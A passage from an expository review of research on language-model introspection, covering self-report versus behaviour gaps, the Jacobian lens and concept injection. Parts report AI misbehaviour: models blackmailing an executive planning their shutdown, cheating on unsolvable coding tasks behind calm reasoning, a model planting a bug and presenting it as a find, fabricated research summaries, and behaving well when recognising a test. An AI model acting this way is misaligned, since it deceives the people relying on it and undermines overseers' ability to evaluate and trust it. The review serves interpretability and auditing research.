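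Hao and colleagues also looked for signs of concealment in Qwen3-8B's activations, using activation patterns that earlier research had linked to traits such as flattery and dishonesty. While the model explained the missing item, its activations correlated most strongly with the pattern for flattery (up to 0.56), followed by "evil" (up to 0.44) and dishonesty (up to 0.41). The researchers take this as evidence that the false explanations follow a systematic internal pattern.

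The evidence for concealment is weak. These are the highest correlations among 50 lists, not averages, and the paper reports no comparison with honest explanations. A polite reply to a user who has just pointed out an omission might resemble the pattern for flattery even if every word were true. If dishonesty were causing the false explanations, its pattern should be weaker when the model discloses the real reason, and suppressing the pattern should make disclosure more common, but nobody has shown either effect for these answers.

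### Swapped choices and choices never made

Choice blindness in people depends on their forgetting what they chose or not insisting on it. A model can usually look up its earlier choice in the conversation. Wu asked 15 models to pick the better of two AI-written answers and explain why, then congratulated them on having preferred the other answer and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33.0 percent of the time.

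In another version, the models gave only their choice in the first turn, without any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false choice 51.7 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent. Three other models became significantly worse at detecting the swap, while six still caught it nearly every time. Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by comparing it with their earlier text, rather than by monitoring their own preferences.

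That seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 failed when it could still read the letter of its original choice. It may have taken the question as a request to argue for the other answer. When Wu described models' choices correctly but added that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched 91.4 percent of the time. When a model explains a swapped choice, the cause may therefore be an inclination to agree with the user more than a mistaken belief about what it chose.

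A cleaner case involves a choice that two models never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE." When the models later had to say which one they had chosen, their answers were spread over all ten options.

We can tell without looking inside the model that these answers cannot be reports of an earlier choice. A model's activations depend entirely on the text it has processed, and every run had the same text up to "DONE," so the model was in the same state at that point in every run. If it had already chosen option 3 in one run, it had chosen option 3 in all of them. The answers differed only because the program picked a token at random when the model answered the later question, so the model had no earlier choice to report, unlike a person who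 has secretly picked a card.

In a control, Shkolnikov wrote into the conversation that the secret choice was number 8. The models then assigned about 99.9 percent probability to number 8, so they can keep a choice and report it. Once a model had named an option at random in the conversation, it stuck to that option about 99 percent of the time and gave reasons that fitted it. Those reasons cannot have produced the choice, because it was random. Like P.S. with the shovel, the models could see what they had picked and based their explanations on that. In another control, Shkolnikov supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, and the models gave the supplied reason.

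## Comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

The hint experiments test a model's explanation of one particular answer. In other studies, researchers ask a model general questions about itself or its attitudes, such as whether it agrees with stereotypes or gives in to pressure, and compare its answers with its behavior. An auditor would want to ask such questions, but most of these studies don't test a suspected cause. A mismatch therefore shows that the model's account is a poor guide to its behavior, but not what influenced that behavior.

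### Rejecting stereotypes and using them

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports an early example. Language models read texts in African American English or standardized American English and answered questions about the speaker. Models such as GPT-4 described African Americans fairly positively when asked about them directly. But they matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standardized American English, and in hypothetical trials they convicted them and sentenced them to death more often.

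*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in eight models of the same period. GPT-4 did well on the usual tests of bias. When a question gave too little information to identify anyone, it correctly said so 98 percent of the time, and it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people." The researchers then told it to write the name of one of two groups next to each word in a list. In one run, it put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones.

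The score for this test is the sum of the shares of stereotypical choices in each half of the list, minus 1, so 0 means no bias and 1 means every choice was stereotypical. The run on race scored 1. In another run, GPT-4 assigned "boy" to five of seven sciences and "girl" to five of seven humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

Bai and colleagues also tested the models' decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a young married couple, Ben and Julia, and then had to suggest who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes affected decisions like this one, though less strongly than they affected the word lists.

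The usual tests asked GPT-4 about social groups, not about its own habits, so it did not, strictly speaking, misreport its behavior. A model can say that women are good managers and, without contradicting itself, still follow a stereotype when it has little other information. But a company that used those answers to predict how GPT-4 would treat job applicants would have been misled.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on models from 2024 and 2025, using 15 of the stereotypes. Without reasoning, the models' average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but those scores came from two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it. The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B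 hardly changed.

Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to weaken learned associations in general, so they also tested words such as "cause," which people rate as neutral but which appear mostly in unpleasant contexts. Reasoning did not weaken those associations. It may instead help a model recognize that it is being tested for stereotypes. That would fit the large reduction for race and guilt, a well-known stereotype, and the lack of one for skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have many other meanings. If so, a low score with reasoning is weak evidence about how a model will make decisions in which the stereotype is harder to spot.

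### Specific questions and shared conversations

A mismatch may also come from a vague question. Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with particular actions at more than about 0.20, whereas the intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether specific questions also predict behavior better in models. They gave 11 models a standard questionnaire about five broad traits, the Big Five, and separate questions about the model's intentions or views regarding a particular task. A typical Big Five item is "I see myself as someone who is cautious," while a specific question asks whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

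The models then did four tasks that tested risk-taking in the card game, going along with other people's opinions (sycophancy), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 54 conditions, varying factors such as its instructions and the randomness of its output, and measured whether its answers and behavior rose and fell together. The table shows the average correlations for the specific questions.

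| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | Questions and task in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five predicted almost nothing in either arrangement, with correlations of at most 0.07. Specific questions clearly helped, but for sycophancy only while the model could still see its answers. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their sycophantic behavior in one did not predict their behavior in the other. The questions had apparently changed what the models did, so agreement between a model's answers and its behavior in a single conversation is weak evidence of how it will treat a user who has not first given it a questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend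 asking the questions in a separate conversation.

The negative correlations for implicit bias seem to mean that models produce more stereotypes when they more strongly intend to avoid them. Kocielnik and colleagues think that training produces both the stated intention and the bias, but the way behavior is scored may be a simpler explanation. The questions come in two versions that describe opposite policies, and the researchers flip the sign of the behavior score to match the policy. If a model endorses fairness more than bias but makes the same stereotyped associations in both versions, flipping the sign could produce a negative correlation by itself. The model would still be failing to follow the policy it endorses, but a stronger intention to be fair would not go with more bias.

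The averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-description and behavior in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation was −0.53 even in a single conversation. Giving the models characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations, but did not make the behavior of any of the other nine match those descriptions. A chatbot given a careful persona may therefore consistently call itself careful while its behavior changes little.

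These correlations compare a model with itself under different conditions. They don't show whether a model that calls itself cautious is more cautious than other models, which someone choosing between them would want to know. Contreras (2026) compared models with one another in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 questions about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, to avoid relying on concepts from human personality. The models answered very consistently over 30 repetitions. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

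On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of language models, which suggests that the replies did differ in ways raters could detect. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation with self-description was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but even then the models' self-descriptions hardly predicted how many words they wrote.

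With only 25 models, each of these correlations is imprecise, and the one for caution could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.49 to 0.16. The questions were also still fairly general ("I tend to..."), and each was asked in a fresh conversation, a setting where Kocielnik and colleagues also found weaker agreement. Contreras's other results suggest that wording matters a great deal. When he asked about the same habits through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to the one from direct statements, so it is unclear which ranking to treat as their self-report.

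Using another language model to check a self-report carries its own risk. For one trait, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely statistically significant, but if it is real, an auditor who relied on model judges would have found these self-reports fairly accurate, while people who read the same replies would not have.

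### Models that misjudge their own version and abilities

Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models how to describe themselves without making their behavior match. Gemini, for instance, could be wrong about its own sampling temperature, a basic setting. It estimated the temperature correctly after Comșa and Shanahan told it that it had one. When they only asked for an estimate, it usually answered incorrectly. In one reply it denied having a temperature and said that "traditional language models" use one.

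Newer models also get basic facts about themselves wrong. In a quick experiment reported in *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were. He left out the system prompt, the instructions a chat service places before a conversation, which normally name the model. The models correctly named their family but not their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. A model that gives its correct version in an ordinary chat may therefore only be repeating the system prompt.

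Variengien also asked the models to estimate their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave themselves about the same score, although Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Variengien suggests that these self-descriptions come more from text about older models than from anything the model has learned from its own behavior. This makes sense, because most pretraining text was written before the model existed and can only describe its predecessors. A model might instead guess low because it doesn't know how high scores on the index now go. But he also let the models search the web and test their own abilities by writing code, and their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came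 from the models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be later models, which an outsider could also have done.

The same model can also describe itself differently depending on how its input is formatted. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, studied the chat template, the formatting that marks which parts of a text come from the user and which from the assistant. Eight small open models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and talked less about feelings with the template than without it. If a researcher uses the template for the questions but not for the behavioral task, the format alone could produce a mismatch between self-report and behavior.

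### Does a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

In the study of home and film choices, people described their own preferences better than observers who had watched every choice. A language model passes the equivalent test of privileged access if it predicts its own behavior better than another model trained on the same examples of that behavior.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, further trained models to predict their own answers. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its reply to a prompt without writing the reply. The researchers then trained a different model on the same facts about the first model's behavior. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. When further training changed a model's behavior, the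 model's predictions tended to change to match.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reports a property of it. That would explain why their models did no better than guessing the most common behavior when asked about some longer answers, which are harder to simulate without writing them out.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama may have predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did because the two models are so different. A fairer comparison would use a model much more like Llama, for example one with the same design trained from a different random starting point. If Llama still predicted itself better than that model did, privileged access would be a much better explanation.

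The study covered 21 open models, some of them nearly identical to each other, with up to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed in grammar and calculated the probability each model assigned to each sentence. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If models can introspect, their answers should match their own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and after the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result, even for nonsense texts with no right answer.

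Song and colleagues have the better control, a near-twin model, but their question is less clearly about the model being tested. A model can answer "Which sentence is better English?" from what it has read about grammar, without consulting its own probabilities. Binder and colleagues asked models directly what they would do, and trained them to answer. Both results could therefore be right. Training may give a model some ability to predict itself, but Binder and colleagues had no near-twin for comparison, so it is unclear how much of Llama's 17-point advantage came from privileged access.

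Tests that don't ask for a self-report find somewhat more evidence of self-knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes tasks in which a model can do better by using knowledge of its own internal states. On these tasks, leading models released since early 2024 showed growing evidence that they could judge their own confidence and anticipate their own answers. A model may therefore have some self-knowledge that a questionnaire misses.

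The most relevant result for an auditor is Binder and colleagues' finding that their models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their own answers. Even a model that predicted its answers perfectly might be unable to identify what caused them. The loan model could predict that it would reject an application without identifying the sentence about religion as the deciding factor. To identify that factor by simulation, it would have to simulate its decision with and without the sentence, and an outsider can already make that comparison by running the model twice.

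## Which internal states a model can put into words

Comparing a model's answers with its behavior can show that an explanation is wrong, but researchers have to look at the model's activations to find out what it was doing instead. In the best-known example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated roughly how large the answer should be, the other worked out only that the last digit is 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

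Claude's explanation looks like a reconstruction. The training data contains many explanations of addition by carrying digits, and presumably none of the method Claude developed. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention the case alongside choice blindness in people. Still, someone who asks how to get 95 usually wants a method they can follow, and the model may have been answering that question. One wrong explanation also can't show whether the model couldn't access its real method or didn't try to describe it.

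### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the Jacobian lens, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find the activation patterns that a model can put into words. The lens estimates how small changes in an activation affect the model's output.

Take the list of numbers that represents one token at layer ℓ, and call it h_ℓ,t, where t is the token's position in the text. A small change to any of these numbers also changes the numbers that come out of the last layer, both for that token and for every later one. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. The researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

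J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

A table from a single text would mix the model's general readiness to say "Spanish" with whatever it happened to be doing with Spanish in that text. Averaging leaves mostly the general readiness. To read an activation, the lens then skips the remaining layers and uses the average table in their place:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

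W_U is the model's table for turning its final numbers into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. The list is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it mainly predicts the next token in the last few. The relevant layers here are those in between.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens pattern at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so a mixture of enough patterns could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to what a few patterns, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such mixture, and the remainder is everything else. The J-space accounts for at most about 10 percent of the variance, which measures how much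 the model's activations differ from one moment to the next.

### Does the model report from the J-space?

To test this, the researchers used concept patterns obtained without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting pattern into its J-space part, which typically held only 6 or 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. They repeated the soccer-and-rugby swap with many different items, using one part of each pattern at a time and scaling both parts to the same strength.

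Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent, although it held about 93 percent of the variance. That small effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed, so the remainder apparently affects the answer only by changing the J-space in later layers.

The contrast is partly a product of the method, because the lens picks out patterns that make words more likely, and a remainder without those patterns was bound to have trouble changing a word. Questions with an unspoken step are better evidence. Asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is," the model answers 8 without mentioning spiders. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer to 6. Across 90 questions of this kind, swapping the J-space part of the hidden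 concept produced the matching new answer 61 percent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 percent of the time, or 6 percent with the J-space contents held fixed. These results are better evidence because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee that the model uses the same pattern to say "ant" and to look up how many legs an ant has.

The model therefore seems to do some of its reasoning with the same patterns it reports from, which is encouraging for self-reports. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The model might be able to report those intermediate results. But reporting 21 would not explain how the model added 4 and 17, and Haiku was wrong about how it had added 36 and 59.

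### Naming a language and writing in it

Some behavior does not depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and set it several tasks. For a Spanish passage, they measured how much of the "Spanish" and "French" patterns each activation contained at every token of the question, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

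Claude now called the Spanish passage French, and it also answered as if the passage were French when a question required it to use the language in some new way. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour." But it still continued the passage in Spanish, and it still noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence, even though its J-space represented the surrounding language as French.

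The researchers had changed only the question, so Claude could still have picked up the language from the passage. That probably helps explain the fluent Spanish, but it doesn't explain the difference between the tasks, because Claude could have used the passage to name the language too and evidently didn't.

Without the swap, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task. An auditor reading the lens would have assumed that the word was guiding the continuation, and Claude would have named the language correctly if asked. Both would have identified the content correctly but misjudged its role. A model's report can be accurate about a content yet unreliable about whether that content drove its behavior.

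Suppose someone asks an unaltered Claude why it continued in Spanish, and it replies that the passage was in Spanish. This is true, and a good explanation for most purposes. But if the answer comes from the J-space, it comes from a copy of the information that Claude did not need to continue in Spanish. Claude would be right because the two copies normally agree. The woman with visual form agnosia was in a similar position when she reached for objects, except that her two sources of information disagreed, so her grip fitted a width she could not judge. Gurnee and colleagues do not report asking the altered Claude why it had written Spanish after calling the passage French, so the language test shows a gap between report and behavior but does not show Claude confabulating an explanation for that gap.

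### A count that appears when someone asks

In other cases, the information enters the J-space only when the model is asked a question that calls for it. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written so that it can break the line in the right place. Claude does this well. But in one passage with lines of about 46 characters, the lens showed no numbers while Claude was preparing to continue the text. Replacing any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties did not move the line break.

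When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-space at 20 positions and Claude answered 46. The same swap now changed its answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never had to state one. The swap changed its answer from F, for "forty," to S, for "sixty." The results were similar across 11 passages.

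| Task | Relevant word or number in the J-space? | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | Yes | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Spot a French sentence in it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Break the line | No | About the right place | Same place |
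| State the line length | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | Yes | F | S |

The swap didn't move the line break, but this is weak evidence by itself because the J-space held hardly any count to swap. The lens also showed no numbers, which is stronger evidence. The lens probably didn't miss them, because it picked up the same kind of number as soon as someone asked.

Claude's correct answer of 46 therefore shows that it can access the count, but not that it could have reported the count while deciding where to break the line. Asking the question changed what it was meant to measure, as Persaud suspected can happen in tests of human awareness. So a model might be able to name an influence afterwards that it could not have reported at the time, which makes its answer to a follow-up question poor evidence that it knowingly left the influence out.

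The J-space can also change while the model's underlying representation of a text barely changes. When the researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, "Python" became much more prominent in the J-space. A separate measure of how the rest of the activation represented the code hardly moved under this instruction, but it moved a lot when they showed Claude real Python. With a sentence in the past tense, the separate measure responded strongly, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. So what the model is ready to report can depend on what someone has told it to think about, and not only on how it has processed the text.

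### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Deliberately avoiding a word seems to require something that saying it does not. In a test loosely modeled on Jacoby's exclusion task, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country implied or a different one. They kept the 63 items on which Claude had at least an 85 percent chance of naming the implied concept when asked for it and at most a 15 percent chance when asked to avoid it. They then removed the concept's lens pattern from either the early or the late part of the middle layers.

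Removing "France" from the late layers made Claude less likely to say France under both instructions, as would be expected if those layers prepare the word. Removing it from the early layers barely changed how often Claude said France when it was supposed to name it, but Claude said it about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. Claude had rarely made this mistake before the removal, so it may still have avoided France most of the time.

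Choosing only items with very good scores risks regression to the mean, the problem Shanks found in awareness tests, because almost any disturbance could make such scores worse. The researchers therefore also removed the pattern for a different concept of the same kind, with a disturbance of equal size, and the effect was significantly smaller. So the early pattern does seem to help Claude hold the word back. A model might then be able to name an influence correctly but lack the representation needed to keep it out of its answer. This gives auditors a reason to test whether the output still shifts after the model is told to ignore something, whatever the model says about it.

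### Ready for words but left unsaid

When a model's report omits an influence that never entered the J-space, the model seems to have lacked access to it. But a model can also omit something that is in the J-space. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. The auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported made-up progress in the field. While Claude was reading the results, the lens had shown "fake," "injection" and "fraud," so Claude had apparently taken them for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model) and could have said so.

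In another experiment on this kind of silence, researchers found pairs of options between which Claude had a clear preference, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of Claude's answer so that it chose the option Claude liked less. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT," in capitals, became much more prominent in the J-space than when they chose the option Claude preferred. Yet Claude went on to argue for the option it had been given in 88 percent of cases, and it never returned to its own preference. In the control cases, the researchers made Claude start with a factual mistake, such as the wrong capital city, or misstate what some other person would obviously prefer, and Claude nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

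This looks more like withholding than a lack of access, although the lens shows only that an objection was ready, not that it was deliberately suppressed. Claude may also have had different reasons to speak up in the two cases. A user would want a wrong capital corrected, but might reasonably ask an assistant to defend either side of a question about food prices.

Unspoken contents can also affect what a model does. One scenario was designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmailing an executive who planned to shut it down. The J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before Claude had written anything. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and it wrote that the scenario was a test in 71 percent of them. After the researchers removed the patterns for words like these, Claude wrote that it was a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. The researchers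 conclude that recognizing the test was one cause of Claude's good behavior, though evidently not the only one.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote an invited commentary on the work, has a simpler explanation for part of this effect. Removing the patterns may mainly stop Claude from writing that it is in a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects recognizing the test to have some effect, because Claude attempted no blackmail even in the runs where it hadn't mentioned a test. A cleaner experiment would compare removing the patterns with just blocking those words in the output.

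### Emotions that change what a model does

A representation of an emotion can influence Claude's behavior without showing in its text, much as an emotion can influence a person who sounds calm. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent particular emotions. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to choose blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. In some of the cheating runs, the text showed no sign of desperation, and the reasoning read as composed and methodical. Weakening the pattern for calm also increased cheating, but the text then sometimes contained obvious outbursts.

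The composed traces omit an influence, since the researchers had changed only the strength of the desperation pattern. A correct report is harder to define because, according to Gurnee and colleagues, the same patterns represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. "I feel desperate" might therefore claim too much, even though the pattern clearly affected the behavior. As with the swaps, the researchers introduced the influence themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often an emotion pattern shapes Claude's conduct without showing in the text.

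Some evidence suggests that emotion words can appear in the J-space without appearing in the model's output. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched plans. This is a single example, and nobody tested whether the panic contributed to the decision.

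Claude's descriptions of its own experience depend on the J-space too. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space contents from some of the middle layers, Claude could still write fluently about its stream of consciousness, but its language became detached and mechanical. The same removal made its language just as flat when it described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so the experiment can't show that Claude's usual, richer descriptions of its own experience are accurate.

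### How far to trust the lens

The lens can show only concepts that have their own token. Blackmail appears as "black," which a reader has to recognize as the start of a longer word, and the lens may miss more abstract ideas. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are connected. If the lens showed "religion," "debt" and "reject" while a model was assessing a loan application, an auditor could not tell whether religion was a reason for the rejection or something the model had disregarded.

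Swaps often fail as well. In a test of 16 kinds of question, swapping one concept for another gave the matching new answer in 76 of 192 trials. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong patterns for them. A failed swap alone therefore doesn't prove that a behavior bypasses the J-space. That conclusion is safer for the continuation in Spanish, because the same swap worked on the same passages when the task was to name the language.

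Eight and 11 passages are very few, but the differences between tasks were so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain which other tasks behave the same way, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict whether a new task will use the J-space. When they removed its strongest contents throughout the text, Claude lost most of its ability to answer questions that required an unspoken step, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A yes-or-no decision on a loan might resemble either kind of task. If it is more like judging whether a text is positive, a sentence about religion could change the decision without ever becoming available for Claude to report, but nobody has tested this.

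The researchers also caused the mismatches between report and behavior that they studied. In an unaltered Claude, the J-space represents Spanish, and Claude both reports Spanish and writes in it. The swap shows that the language Claude reports can differ from the one it writes in, which is good evidence that reporting and writing use the information differently. It doesn't show how often they differ without intervention. The hint experiments and the loan decisions are better evidence of that, but they can't show where in the model the influence was.

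Nanda and two junior researchers tried to repeat the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Swapping lens patterns changed what the model reported, but only weakly. The lens found the expected hidden concepts in tests with foreign languages and typing errors, and telling the model to think about something moderately changed what the lens showed. The tests of planned rhymes and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this may be because the replication had mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

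Nanda's most important result concerns questions with an unspoken step, like the one about the spider. Swapping the hidden concept seemed to work at first, but swapping the final answer turned out to be more effective. The patterns for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other, in which case the swap is weak evidence that the model reasoned through France. Gurnee's team had checked for this in Claude and found that swapping the hidden concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda finds this convincing for Claude and suspects that his questions for Qwen were too easy.

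He considers it well established that some internal working memory exists, and says he has replicated the core claims. That seems a little generous given the failures, and the tests he describes do not include those with the Spanish passage or the line lengths. The evidence that a model can report content without using it, or use content without having it ready to report, still comes from one company's models.

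Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean." Nanda's team found that these tokens appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences, and that weakening their patterns made the model worse at recognizing puns and continuing rhymes. A lens with an English vocabulary would probably have missed this. Nanda calls the result preliminary. If it holds up, the lens may miss some of what a model is ready to put into words because of how its vocabulary divides up the language.

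He expects the lens to help auditors form hypotheses, as when it showed "injection" while Claude was reading the invented search results. He is less confident that it can confirm them, because he expects many false positives and nobody has yet measured how common they are.

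## Planting a concept and asking the model whether it notices

Asking a model whether anyone has changed its activations is a useful test of self-report, because researchers who plant a concept know the right answer. Nobody asked Claude this question in the J-space experiments.

Lindsey told nine Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked each whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the pattern for one of 50 random words and kept it in place while the model answered. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, counting a success only if the model answered coherently, said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before using the word.

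Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and the 20 percent is probably a little high because it comes from the best of many settings, but the gap between the two rates is too large for either of these to explain.

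### What would count as introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria for an introspective report, two of which came up earlier. Accuracy requires the description to be right, and grounding requires it to depend on the state it describes.

The third criterion, internality, requires that this dependence run through the network and not through text the model has already written. Gemini's estimate of its own temperature and one of Claude's answers both failed this test. Claude first denied detecting a thought, then compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters," remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes.

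The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation, which means that the model registers a fact about its own state before putting it into words. If researchers push a model towards the word "bread" and ask what it is thinking about, it may say "bread" only because that word has become likely, without having recognized anything. Lindsey therefore asks whether there is an injected thought at all, because the pattern for "bread" has no obvious connection with the answer "yes." He treats success on this question as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, not as proof.

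The model failed most trials, and in some of them it wrongly denied an injection even though the injected concept appeared in its reply. After an injection of "ocean," Claude replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey notes that some ability to detect the injection might still have been active but masked by something like an impulse to refuse.

In another experiment, he did not mention injection to Claude. He wrote an out-of-place word, "bread," into Claude's side of the conversation and then asked about it. Claude normally said the word had been an accident. But when he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude accepted it as intended. So the model seems to check its earlier activations when it judges whether it meant something. People in the choice blindness experiments made no comparable check when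 they explained the wrong photograph. Researchers can also produce a sincere-sounding false claim of intent by injecting the matching pattern.

### A concept removed before the question

Lindsey left the injected pattern in place while Claude answered, so Claude could have been reacting to a continuing disturbance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then switched the injection off before asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The only trace left was in the stored results of processing the earlier text, which the model uses when processing later text.

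They read the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers. With an accurate description of the procedure, an injection raised that probability from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. They then added a document that explained how information from earlier text reaches later computation and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. The table shows the effect, with sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) calculated from the usual formulas.

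| Prompt | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
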